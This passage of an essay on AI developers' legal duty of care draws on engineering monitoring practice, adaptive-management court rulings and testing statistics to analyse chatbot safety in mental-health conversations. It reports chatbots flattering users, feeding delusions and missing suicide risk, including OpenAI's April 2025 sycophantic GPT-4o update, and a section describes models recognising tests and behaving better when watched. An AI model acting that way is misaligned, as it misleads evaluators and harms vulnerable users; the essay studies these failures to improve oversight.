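or 100 − (5 × 6) = 70 millimetres. If staff read the instruments only once a week, the trigger drops to 45 millimetres. If the engineer expects 40 millimetres of movement even in ordinary soil, there will be many false alarms. And if the wall could move 100 millimetres before anyone could fit a strut, no trigger would be low enough and the method would be useless.

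*What is the observational method?*, from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, points out that engineers can save money by planning to use the method from the start of a project. Engineers often think of it as a way to rescue projects that are already in trouble. Europe's design code for ground works has included the method since 2004.

The method assumes that the engineer can put limits on the unknown. Geology and a few boreholes may not show which kind of clay lies under a site, but they usually show how bad the ground could be. Step 5 is much harder under deep uncertainty.

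### The Nicoll Highway collapse

In April 2004 workers in Singapore were digging a trench 33 metres deep for an underground railway beside the six-lane Nicoll Highway. The ground was mostly soft marine clay, and nobody there had dug so deep in such clay before. Two concrete walls held back the soil. As the trench deepened, workers fitted rows of steel struts between the walls, with horizontal beams called walers to spread the force of each strut.

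According to Endicott (2013), in *Case Histories of Failure of Deep Excavation*, the designers had made two serious mistakes. They made the walls too weak because their computer model overestimated the strength of the clay, and they made the connections between the struts and the walers about half as strong as they should have been. Instruments inside the walls showed more bending than the designers had predicted. When the movement passed the alarm level, the project team raised the level, and later raised it again. Each time it relied on a back analysis, which means changing the assumptions in a model until its results fit the measurements. The revised model matched the largest movement but not the shape of the bend. It also implied that the load on the struts was rising, but the gauges showed no such rise. Endicott thinks a proper back analysis would have revealed a problem with the struts.

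The strut gauges gave readings every hour, but the team had set their alarms only for overloading. One strut in the lowest row lost four-fifths of its intended initial load within an hour of installation, and its load never rose above 35 per cent of the design value. No alarm went off, even though a strut with so little load barely supports the wall. All nine rows together were providing only 67 per cent of the support in the design.

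At about 8 a.m. on April 20, staff saw walers buckling. The site engineer checked the computer, found the strut forces below their alarm levels and was reassured. Workers tried to strengthen the walers with concrete while the buckling spread, and the struts made loud thuds for six hours. The order to evacuate came in mid-afternoon. At about 3.30 p.m. an 80-metre section collapsed, killing four workers, and part of the highway sank by as much as 13 metres.

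The Singapore Government's *Committee of Inquiry Concludes String of Critical Design Errors Caused Collapse* (2005) summarises the official inquiry, which blamed the builder, a joint venture led by Japan's Nishimatsu. Staff had not read important wall instruments daily during critical periods, and nobody had issued a stop-work order. All the experts agreed that work in that area should not have continued, given the second back analysis. The committee warned that a back analysis done to justify continuing work becomes "a treacherous contrivance". It recommended prosecuting Nishimatsu, three of its managers and an engineer at the Land Transport Authority, the public body responsible for the railway.

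Relaxing a limit can be reasonable. American regulators relaxed the clozapine limits, but only after decades of experience. At Nicoll Highway, the team had no comparable evidence that more movement was safe, and it was trying to do two months' work in one to meet a handover date. If a developer relaxes a safety limit just before a launch, a court could ask what it had learned since it set the limit.

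After the collapse, the authority began hiring monitoring firms itself instead of having builders hire them. Site staff also had to immediately report any reading above a trigger level to a committee that included senior staff.

### Adaptive management in American courts

*Adaptive Management in Geotechnics* (2022) links Peck's method with adaptive management, a term from ecology. C.S. Holling and his colleagues set out the approach in a 1978 book. Craig and Ruhl (2014), in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management*, describe it as a structured, repeated process of adjusting measures as circumstances change or as managers learn how well earlier measures worked. In the most ambitious form of adaptive management, managers run experiments. They might thin the trees differently in two parts of a forest, predict what will happen to the owls in each, and use the results to revise the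 plan for the whole forest.

This fits awkwardly with American administrative law, under which an agency studies a proposal, hears objections and makes a final decision that a court can review. If the agency keeps changing its plan, it is hard for a judge to know what to review.

Ruhl and Fischman (2010), in *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, found 120 federal court decisions that used the phrase "adaptive management" and narrowed these down to 69 cases about managing the environment or natural resources. In 31 decisions, the court ruled on whether the use of adaptive management was lawful. The government lost more than half of these, a poor record given how much courts usually defer to agencies, although it lost some for other reasons.

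The judges generally liked the idea of adaptive management, but they objected to what Ruhl and Fischman call "a/m-lite", a diluted version that in extreme cases amounts to a promise to respond somehow to whatever happens. Ruhl and Fischman attribute this dilution largely to tight budgets and political pressure. They cite a study of the biological objectives in plans for national wildlife refuges. The agency's handbook sets five criteria for these objectives, such as being measurable and having a deadline, and the objectives seldom met even two of them.

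*Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne* (2007) concerned a detailed plan to protect the delta smelt, a small threatened fish that lives where California's Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers meet. Large pumps there send water south and can kill the fish. Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardise the survival of a protected species. The US Fish and Wildlife Service accepted that pumping would harm the smelt but concluded that the plan's protective measures, including a monitoring scheme, would avoid or reduce the damage.

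The scheme had separate criteria for each month, based on factors such as water temperature, the presence of spawning females and the number of fish caught in the pumping works. If a reading met a criterion, a working group of experts would decide whether it needed to meet. The group could recommend less pumping or other changes, and a management team would decide whether to make them. Judge Oliver Wanger found that the agencies had to follow this process but that "nothing requires that any actions ever be taken". He ruled this part of the Service's opinion unlawful.

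California's water department had defended the scheme with an argument that AI developers might also use. It said that nobody could estimate how many smelt there were or fully explain why the number rose and fell, so the experts needed freedom to respond as they thought best. Wanger agreed that they needed some flexibility, but the law also required reasonable certainty that they would protect the fish. He thought the agencies could commit to definite standards and enforceable measures without fixing every response in advance. He contrasted the scheme with a conservation plan near Sacramento under which managers could change the fee that property developers paid for wildlife land, but the developers always had to pay something.

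A year later Wanger approved the adaptive part of a plan for salmon in the same water system, though he found other faults in the plan. That part imposed definite requirements on the operators and required the agencies to reopen their formal review of the danger to the fish if the water reached 56 degrees Fahrenheit. The Fish and Wildlife Service also replaced its smelt plan in 2008. The new plan required the operators to keep the flow in two river channels within set limits when certain events occurred, such as the water reaching 12 degrees Celsius. Wanger later rejected the Service's justification for those limits, but a federal appeals court reinstated them in 2014. An agency that commits to a number may therefore have to defend it in court, which gives the agency a reason to stay vague.

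Other courts have been just as strict when a statute protects a particular species. In *Animal Welfare Institute v. Beech Ridge Energy* (2009), a federal judge in Maryland halted construction of a wind farm that was likely to kill endangered bats. The company had agreed to consult a committee about the "potential for adaptive management", but the judge considered this commitment too discretionary. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a wildlife opinion on an Alaskan oil project partly because it relied on vague measures to protect polar bears.

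Courts have been more lenient when the law requires only that an agency study the environmental effects of its plans. In *Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership v. Salazar* (2010), a federal appeals court accepted loosely described adaptive management in a plan for gas drilling across more than 270,000 acres of Wyoming. The plan did not authorise any particular well, and the agency would have to study each site later.

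A 2018 memorandum from the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, concludes that courts tend to uphold plans that set specific monitoring procedures and link thresholds to particular actions. Fischman and Ruhl's follow-up study, *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, likewise found that courts had overturned some weak plans and demanded more rigour, but that flexibility still conflicted with the law's concern for openness, public participation and final decisions. Craig and Ruhl want to change administrative law to make more room for adaptation. Houck's *Nature or Nuture* (2010) describes the opposite view, held by the legal scholar Bruce Pardy, who fears that without legal constraints adaptive management "becomes anything one wants it to be".

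### Five tests for a promise to monitor

Engineering practice and these rulings suggest five questions to ask a developer that promises to monitor its system and adjust it:

1. What will it measure? The measurement should change before people get hurt, or at least soon enough to protect the next person. A reading that is too low may be as worrying as one that is too high.
2. What reading is the trigger? The developer should write this down before release and record its reasons if it later changes it.
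3. What will it do when a reading reaches the trigger? A meeting is not enough. The response should be ready, like the spare struts in Chicago.
4. Will there be time? The developer has to add up how long it takes to collect the data, notice the problem, decide and act, and compare the total with how fast the harm could grow.
5. Who must act? Someone needs both the duty and the power to stop the work, even if this means missing a deadline. It helps if this person does not report to the manager responsible for the deadline.

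No court has to apply these tests to an AI developer. Judge Wanger was enforcing a statute that sets a demanding goal, while negligence law requires only reasonable care. But a plaintiff's expert could use the tests to show a jury what a careful developer would have planned. The plaintiff would still have to prove that a proper plan would have prevented the injury. If no reading would have reached a trigger in time, leaving that trigger out of the plan did not cause the injury.

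### Speed, recall and what to measure

AI systems can do harm much faster than clay moves. An AI agent with access to a company's files might delete or leak them within minutes, before any committee could meet. Its developer would need to build in an automatic cut-off or restrict what the agent could do from the start.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can usually meet Peck's condition that the design must remain changeable, because it can modify or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot change or recall the copies. By Peck's reasoning, a developer that plans to publish the weights must settle its doubts about serious dangers before release instead of relying on later adjustment.

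Monitoring may also come too late for the first victim. Laboratory tests after the Nicoll Highway collapse showed that the connections lost most of their strength as soon as they began to give way. A conversation with a suicidal user can also go wrong with little warning. If the user dies, the developer may learn from the death and protect later users, but promising to do so does not excuse omitting a precaution that was already available.

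Choosing what to measure is harder still. Engineers can calculate how far a concrete wall will bend before it breaks, but nobody has a comparable theory of how much flattery from a chatbot it takes to make a vulnerable person delusional. Powderham and O'Brien, two engineers who have written about the limits of Peck's method, stress that its users must identify the critical observations and be able to obtain them and act on them in time. At Terminal 5 of London's Heathrow Airport, their example, the design engineers could not count on getting reliable readings, and an AI developer may not even know which readings it needs.

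Developers can run experiments more easily than wildlife agencies, which seldom had the money for proper ones. Software companies routinely give two versions of a product to different groups of users and compare the results. A chatbot company could do the same to find out which measurements predict harm, but it would need users' consent and a rule for stopping early if one version seemed dangerous.

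A developer should not let good readings outweigh direct reports of trouble until it knows which measurements matter. At Nicoll Highway, people could see the steel buckling while the computer showed every strut force below its alarm level. If parents or doctors report that a chatbot is encouraging a patient's delusions, normal test scores are a poor reason to ignore those reports.

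## Deciding how much testing was owed before release

Peck's engineers drilled boreholes before they designed anything. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is a test conversation, in which a person or a program sends the model the kind of message a user might send and somebody grades the reply. Even without an explanation of the model, a court can find out which conversations the developer tried before release, how many there were, what it counted as a failure and how it responded to the failures it found.

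Under *Borel*, the asbestos case, a manufacturer must test its product as thoroughly as the danger requires, but the court didn't specify how much testing that is. Matthew and Maria Raine, who sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their teenage son killed himself, allege that the company's testing was badly inadequate (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). An invented example can show how a court might decide how much testing would have been enough.

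### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that will have 20 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations that show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, 30,000 of the new chatbot's users would have such conversations every week. Assume that each of them has one exchange that matters, and that the chatbot's reply is either acceptable or harmful. Before release, the company runs 3,000 test conversations about suicide, and every reply is acceptable. How dangerous could the chatbot still be?

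Let p be the true probability of a harmful reply. One test goes well with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians commonly draw the line at luck of 1 in 20, so they look for the value of p at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

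p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, which drug companies use, under regulators' guidance, for a side effect that never appeared in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. With 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit is 0.1 per cent, or up to 30 harmful replies a week in 30,000 conversations. To lower the limit to one harmful reply a week, the company needs 90,000 clean tests.

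The limit means that if the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 such test runs would come out clean. It is not an estimate of the rate, which may be zero, and it does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance of the rate being lower. The rule applies only to a clean record. A single harmful reply in 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16 per cent. The company could always get a clean record by having the chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all, but that would also cause harm.

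The rule works for subgroups too. If only 300 of the 3,000 tests imitate teenagers, the limit for teenagers is 1 per cent.

### Putting a range into the Hand formula

Hand's formula needs a probability, and the company has only a range that starts at zero. We can assume that one harmful reply in 100 causes an additional death, and value each death at $13 million, close to the figure the US Department of Transportation has used in recent years to weigh safety rules. Thirty harmful replies a week is 1,560 a year, which would mean 15.6 deaths and a loss of about $203 million. If each test costs $5, the figures are as follows.

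| Clean tests | Upper limit on harmful replies | Most per week | Largest expected loss per year | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 300 | $2 billion | $1,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 | $203 million | $15,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3 | $20 million | $150,000 |
| 90,000 | 0.0033% | 1 | $6.8 million | $450,000 |

Going from 3,000 tests to 90,000 costs another $435,000 and lowers the top of the range by $196 million. Putting those two numbers on either side of Hand's inequality would not show that the company was careless to stop at 3,000, because testing narrows the range but does not itself remove any harm. If the chatbot gives a harmful reply once in ten million conversations, it will still do so after the 90,000th test. The extra tests are worth paying for only if they might reveal a problem that the company would then fix, or a reason not to release the chatbot.

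Suppose the true rate is 0.05 per cent, so the chatbot gives 15 harmful replies a week and the expected loss is about $101 million a year. Such a chatbot would have a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure, but in 90,000 tests it would fail about 45 times. If the company could then halve the rate for $2 million, it would prevent about $51 million of harm in the first year, a net gain of $49 million. The extra tests are therefore worth their $435,000 cost if there is even a 1 per cent chance that the chatbot is this bad. Jurors can decide whether the chance was above 1 per cent without working out exactly what it was.

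Lawyers could contest every assumption in this calculation. Nobody has measured how many harmful replies lead to a death. If one in 10,000 does, the expected loss at a rate of 0.05 per cent falls to about $1 million a year, and the $2 million repair takes four years to pay for itself. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out people who are injured but survive, and a jury doesn't have to accept $13 million as the value of a life.

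Five dollars per test is probably too much if a machine both runs and grades it. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a test built from real users' chat logs, lists computing costs of $34 to $228 for a full run on one model, which covers several thousand replies. But $5 is too little if a clinician has to read each conversation. At $25 each, the extra 87,000 tests would cost about $2.2 million, and they would be worth it only if the chance of a rate that bad were above 4 or 5 per cent.

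### How 3,000 tests can amount to 30

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and that the company has drawn them from the conversations its users will actually have, and neither assumption is likely to be quite true. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions about suicide to several models, 100 times each. This produced 3,000 replies per model, but the failures were concentrated in a few questions. Clinicians had rated six of the questions as the most dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave a direct answer to one of these 81 per cent of the time and almost never to the other five. Without that one question, GPT-5.1 would have looked nearly perfect on the most dangerous questions.

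In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) show how to use this unevenness. For each test question, they estimate the probability that the model will give a bad reply, which can be above zero even when every reply so far has been good. The worst question in a set of 1,000 is usually riskier than the worst in a set of 100. If p is the probability for the worst of n questions, −ln(−ln p) rises roughly in a straight line with ln n. They fit the line to the ten riskiest questions and extend it to larger sets.

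In one study, researchers used 900 requests for instructions on making dangerous substances to forecast the risk in a set of 90,000. In 86 per cent of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth. That margin is wide, the difference between one harmful reply a week and ten. The method also assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones, and it may not work as well for conversations with suicidal people. Still, it would give the hypothetical chatbot company a cheaper option than running all 90,000 tests, and a court could ask why the company did not try it.

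A clean record also depends on the grader. If the grader notices only half of the harmful replies, the upper limit after 3,000 tests doubles to 0.2 per cent. The AI model that graded replies for *DelusionEval* came from earlier work, where it agreed with human judgements about 78 per cent of the time. People are not reliable graders either. When Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants grade the same replies, the assistants' scores had a correlation of only 0.41. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for problems, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same advice would help a judge who hears that a company found no problems.

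### Testing the product that people will use

Most researchers test a model through its API, which lets one program send messages to another. Ordinary users type into a website or an app, where the company may add standing instructions, filters and a memory. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether this changes the replies. They ran 56 conversations, trying each of 14 opening messages on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both the API and the website. The openings involved conspiracy theories, psychosis or mania, and pseudo-science, and an AI model called Kimi K2 played the user for 20 turns. Assistants pasted the messages into the website by hand and graded each reply for eight kinds of behaviour, including flattery, feeding a delusion and suggesting outside help.

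ChatGPT-4o scored nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 scored better through the API than on the website, though the gap was smaller, so a developer relying on API results would have thought the website version safer than it was.

The results also went out of date quickly. In mid-August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good through the API. By early October the proportions had reversed under the same model name, probably because of an update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports scores on a mental health test of 27 per cent for the August 15 version and 93 per cent for the October 3 version. Fourteen conversations for each combination of model and interface are too few for a precise comparison, but the differences are large enough to matter in court. A developer should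 test the product its customers will use, because a good result for an earlier version is weak evidence about the current one.

The users in these tests can also be too frank. Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*, tested eight models on 16 scripts, each with 12 messages from a user who gradually becomes deluded and then proposes something dangerous. A doctor wrote the scripts in pairs, with the user open about the delusion and the plan in one version and only hinting at them in the other. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested getting help. Each conversation had six opportunities to suggest it, and the models did so an average of 2.9 times with frank users and 1.6 times with those who hinted. In one script, a user who has been hinting at suicide ends with what sounds like a tourist's question, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answers it cheerfully.

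Sixteen scripts cannot show how often this happens to the public. The user's lines are also fixed, so a firm early reply cannot change what the user says next. The differences between models are more useful to a plaintiff, who can point to a rival that did better. Gemini 2.5 Flash offered no help in 11 of the 16 scripts, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 offered none in only one.

### Long conversations and simulated patients

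Moore and colleagues selected 589 conversation excerpts, mostly about 20 messages long, from chat logs shared by eighteen people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They gave each model an excerpt up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and graded the reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave replies linked to delusions, such as claims to be sentient, 16 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent in the original logs. Part of that improvement arises because the researchers chose harmful stretches of those logs. Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both did worse on delusions than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

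Even GPT-5.4 did worse in long conversations. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, it failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 per cent of its replies, and this rose to 41.1 per cent when the researchers included the 350 messages that had come before. Failing to discourage self-harm is less serious than encouraging it, and in the main test GPT-5.4 never helped anyone to harm themselves. But if the hypothetical company used single messages for all 3,000 of its tests, it has learned very little about how its chatbot behaves in long conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which examines logs from 19 people who reported harm from using chatbots, also found that chatbots claimed to be sentient or declared romantic interest much more often in longer conversations. Long conversations may cause such replies or result from them.

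*DelusionEval* also has gaps. Eighteen people cannot represent everyone a chatbot might harm, the models had no memory of earlier sessions, and their replies never influenced what the user wrote next. To see how a whole conversation unfolds, a developer needs someone to talk to the model, and for thousands of conversations this will usually be another AI model playing a patient.

In Frances (2026), *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe*, the software researchers Monperrus and Stenqvist propose testing chatbots with simulated patients based on clinical descriptions of psychosis, eating disorders and other conditions. They want to find out whether a chatbot that handles the first mention of suicide well still responds well after 20, 50 or 100 exchanges. Their claim that AI safety teams do not do this was an overstatement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card* had already described pre-release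 tests on very long conversations, and its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes mental health tests with simulated users.

A simulated patient may not behave much like a real one. In one conversation run by Kirgis and colleagues, the simulated user reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, all while continuing to chat, and ChatGPT-5 went along with it. Monperrus and Stenqvist had not yet validated their simulations when they spoke to Frances. They planned to have clinicians check the simulations and to test their scoring on cases with known outcomes. A court should expect the same checks from any developer that relies on simulated patients.

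### Replaying real conversations

Tests can exaggerate a danger as well as miss it. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Slingshot AI, tested the company's mental health chatbot, Ash, on published sets of questions and then examined 20,000 real conversations. On the suicide and self-harm questions, Ash's failure rates ranged from 0.4 to 11 per cent, though the top figure counts every direct answer as a failure, even when the question was harmless. In the real conversations, psychologists found three people at risk of self-harm who had not received crisis information. They found no such failure for anyone at risk of suicide. One reason for the difference is that the tests left out a separate safety filter that protects Ash's real users.

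No missed suicide risks were found in 20,000 conversations, but most of those conversations had nothing to do with suicide and so could not have failed in this way. The paper's failure rates imply that an AI grader flagged about 800 of them for suicide or self-harm. No failures in 800 conversations puts the upper limit on the failure rate at nearly 0.4 per cent, compared with 0.015 per cent if all 20,000 are counted. At the higher limit, the invented chatbot would have more than 100 failures a week. The limit should be higher still, because some of the 800 conversations concerned only self-harm and the psychologists did not read the conversations that the grader had passed.

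A company that already has users can test a new model on their past conversations before releasing it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company takes ChatGPT conversations from people who allow it to use their data, removes the last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and uses a program to grade it. OpenAI forecast that the share of replies breaking its mental health rules would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. It checked the method by replaying conversations with the previous model, whose real failure rates it knew, and the typical forecast was off by a factor of only 1.2.

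Those percentages are shares of all the replies sampled, including those about homework and recipes. If 1 per cent of the replies dealt with mental health, an overall failure rate of 0.02 per cent would be 2 per cent among those replies. The method also changes only the last reply, so it cannot show where a conversation would have gone if the new model had been answering from the start. But it uses what real people wrote. OpenAI already does it, so another large chatbot company could hardly call it impractical, though a company launching its first chatbot would have no past conversations to replay.

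### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when a conversation looks like a test. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less until the test was over, but a language model can learn the signs of a test during training without anyone intending it. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 has a section on "metagaming", its term for a model reasoning about how people are testing or grading it. Moore and colleagues worried that they had accidentally given signs of a test. To protect privacy, their software replaced real names with invented full names, sometimes including professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat.

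More tests of the same kind do not help if the hypothetical chatbot can tell that it is being tested, because even 90,000 clean results would show only how it behaves during tests. The company could mix replays of real conversations with invented ones and compare the failure rates, or search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. A court can ask whether the company did either, and how it responded to any bad results.

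### Releasing the chatbot to a few people first

A pilot with 1 per cent of users, like a low first dose in a drug trial, also produces evidence. For the invented chatbot, that would be 200,000 people, about 300 of whom would talk about suicide each week. After ten weeks, the company would have about 3,000 real conversations on the subject. If all of them went well, the upper limit on the failure rate would again be 0.1 per cent, but this time for real people using the finished product.

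Reaching 90,000 conversations in this way would take 300 weeks, or nearly six years. A small release is therefore good for finding common problems that nobody thought to test for, while artificial tests are better for rare problems that someone has anticipated. If the first users are employees and enthusiastic volunteers, they may be less vulnerable than the public, which would make a good result misleading. The company also needs a set condition for stopping the expansion.

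OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment", but with GPT-5.6 it varied the strictness of the safeguards. It began with filters that block about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as before, and said it would make them interfere less with innocent users as it learned more.

Monperrus and Stenqvist think it unconscionable to use the public as "experimental guinea pigs". Their objection is strongest when a company uses a small release in place of tests it could have run without endangering anyone. A small release is easier to defend once those tests are complete and the company can answer the remaining questions only through real use.

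### The cost of waiting

While a company tests a chatbot, the people it would help have to wait. Stamatis and colleagues cite research showing that only 6.9 per cent of people with mental disorders worldwide receive effective treatment, and that typical waits to see an American psychiatrist are 43 to 67 days. They also report that nearly half of people with mental health conditions have turned to language models for support. Their employer sells such a product, but the shortage of care is real. Au Yeung and colleagues, who are far more critical of chatbots, cite a trial in which the chatbot Therabot reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety.

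Suppose the invented chatbot prevents one death in every 10,000 conversations about suicide, or three deaths a week. If harmful replies occurred at the upper limit of their rate after 3,000 tests, they would cause about one death every three weeks. A six-week delay would then lead to more deaths than the flaw could cause in a year. Under Hand's formula, the deaths from the delay count in the developer's favor, as part of the burden of the precaution.

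But the one in 10,000 is as much a guess as the assumption that one harmful reply in 100 causes a death. A company that wants credit for lives saved should have evidence that its own chatbot saves them. The delay may also be short, since a computer can run 90,000 brief test conversations within days. Longer studies need not take years either. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and on February 23 researchers at Mount Sinai in New York published a study showing that it gave crisis alerts inconsistently to users who described specific plans for self-harm (Becker's Behavioral Health, *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, 2026). If outsiders could do this study within two months of the launch, OpenAI could presumably have done it before.

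Most releases are updates, and people can keep using the old version while the company tests the new one. Delay deprives them only of the improvement, though that is sometimes large. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 showed about a third as much bad behaviour as ChatGPT-4o on the website, so another three months of testing would have left people with the more dangerous model for longer. A developer in that position may be right to release the replacement after 3,000 tests and run the other 87,000 afterwards. A developer adding a memory to a chatbot that already works tolerably well would find it much harder to explain why it could not wait a fortnight to finish the tests first.

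## Monitoring after release and deciding when to change the system

A developer that releases a chatbot after 3,000 clean tests will learn about its rarer faults from its users. To catch them in time, it has to collect signals from real conversations and complaints, compare them with a baseline, act when a measurement reaches a trigger, check that the action worked, and record what it decided and why. It has to repeat these steps with each update, which may bring new faults. A developer that settles the steps before release can answer the five questions that engineering practice suggests for any promise to monitor. But how well the steps protect people depends on the numbers the developer chooses, and some that look reasonable work rather badly.

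### Choosing the trigger

The invented chatbot has about 30,000 conversations about suicide a week. Suppose the company draws 10,000 of them at random, has a program grade the replies, and asks a clinician to confirm any that the program marks as harmful. In a normal week, the clinician confirms two. That implies about six among all 30,000, so even a normal week is not safe, and the company should keep trying to lower the rate. The weekly count is meant only to show whether the chatbot has become worse.

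Luck alone will produce some weeks with no harmful replies and some with four. When events are rare, independent of one another and equally likely from week to week, their number follows the Poisson distribution. If the average is λ, the chance of counting exactly k is

(λᵏ × e^(−λ)) ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1). With λ = 2, the chances of counting anything from 0 to 6 add up to 99.55 per cent. That leaves 0.45 per cent for seven or more, so a trigger at seven gives a false alarm about once in 220 weeks, or once every four years.

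If an update triples the rate, the average count rises to six, but the chance of reaching seven in a given week is only 39 per cent. The chance that four weeks will pass without an alarm is about one in seven. On average the alarm takes two and a half weeks, and in that time the chatbot gives about 30 more harmful replies than usual. The company can detect the change sooner by lowering the trigger or by grading more conversations.

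| Conversations graded per week | Trigger | False alarms | Chance of catching a tripling in a given week | Average extra harmful replies before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | Once in 220 weeks | 39% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 5 | Once in 19 weeks | 71% | 17 |
| 30,000 | 14 | Once in 276 weeks | 86% | 14 |

A trigger at five gives nearly three false alarms a year. Withdrawing the model at every alarm would disrupt many people needlessly, and staff might start to ignore the alarms. But a false alarm causes little disruption if the response at five is for a clinician to read the flagged conversations the same day and look for a cause. The company can use both triggers, reviewing conversations at five and restoring the previous version at seven.

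Grading all 30,000 conversations prevents about 16 harmful replies per tripling compared with the first arrangement. This is worth about $2.1 million on the earlier assumptions that one harmful reply in 100 causes a death and that a death counts as $13 million. If a program grades each conversation for five cents, grading the extra 20,000 each week costs $52,000 a year, which is worthwhile even if the company expects a tripling only once in 40 years. If a clinician had to read the extra conversations at $25 each, the cost would be $26 million a year, which would be very hard to justify.

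Real counts will vary more than the formula predicts, because the number of people in crisis changes with the season and the news, so false alarms will be somewhat more common. A company that compares each week only with the week before may also never notice a rate that rises by 5 per cent a week, though it would double in about 14 weeks. The company has to keep both the baseline and the definition of what it is counting fixed. If it widens its definition of a crisis conversation until mild cases make up half the sample, the normal count falls to one and a tripled count to three. The tripled count would then reach a trigger of seven in only 3 per cent of weeks.

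Checking a repair also takes more than one good week. If the repair did nothing and the rate is still tripled, the sample will contain two or fewer harmful replies in about 6 per cent of weeks. After a false alarm, the count will probably fall back to about two whatever the company does, and the company may credit a useless repair. A written record lets a later engineer or a court see what the company knew when it declared the problem solved. The rules of evidence limit how far a plaintiff can use the repair itself to prove carelessness.

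### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when training the new version. The company's early view was that this reward and several other changes, which had each looked useful alone, had together weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery.

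The usual pre-release tests had mostly looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, comparing a small number of users of the new version with users of the old one, and those given the new version seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that staff called this version HH and that it also made people more likely to come back every day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong, because it was too eager to praise the user and to keep the conversation going. OpenAI describes the warning more mildly, saying that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off. It had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It chose to rely on the test results over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

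Users complained immediately. One jokingly asked ChatGPT about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and got an encouraging reply. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces a Tuesday post in which the chief executive, Sam Altman, said that free users already had the old version back and that he hoped paying users would get it later that day. The episode lasted about five days, and ChatGPT had some 500 million users at the time.

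OpenAI then promised to let problems with personality, deception or reliability block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an extra trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and said it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI could argue that releasing HH was not careless because the testers' unease was vague and it could reverse the update within days, as it did. A plaintiff would reply that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and that OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the rival developer Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that such a test was impractical. Waiting would have done little harm, because users already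 had a working model. The plaintiff seems to have the better argument, though she would still have to connect her injury to the few days before the reversal.

Most injured users would find that difficult, partly because the version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG and dating from late March, was already sycophantic. Altman had said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A comparison with GG could show that HH was worse, but not that GG was safe.

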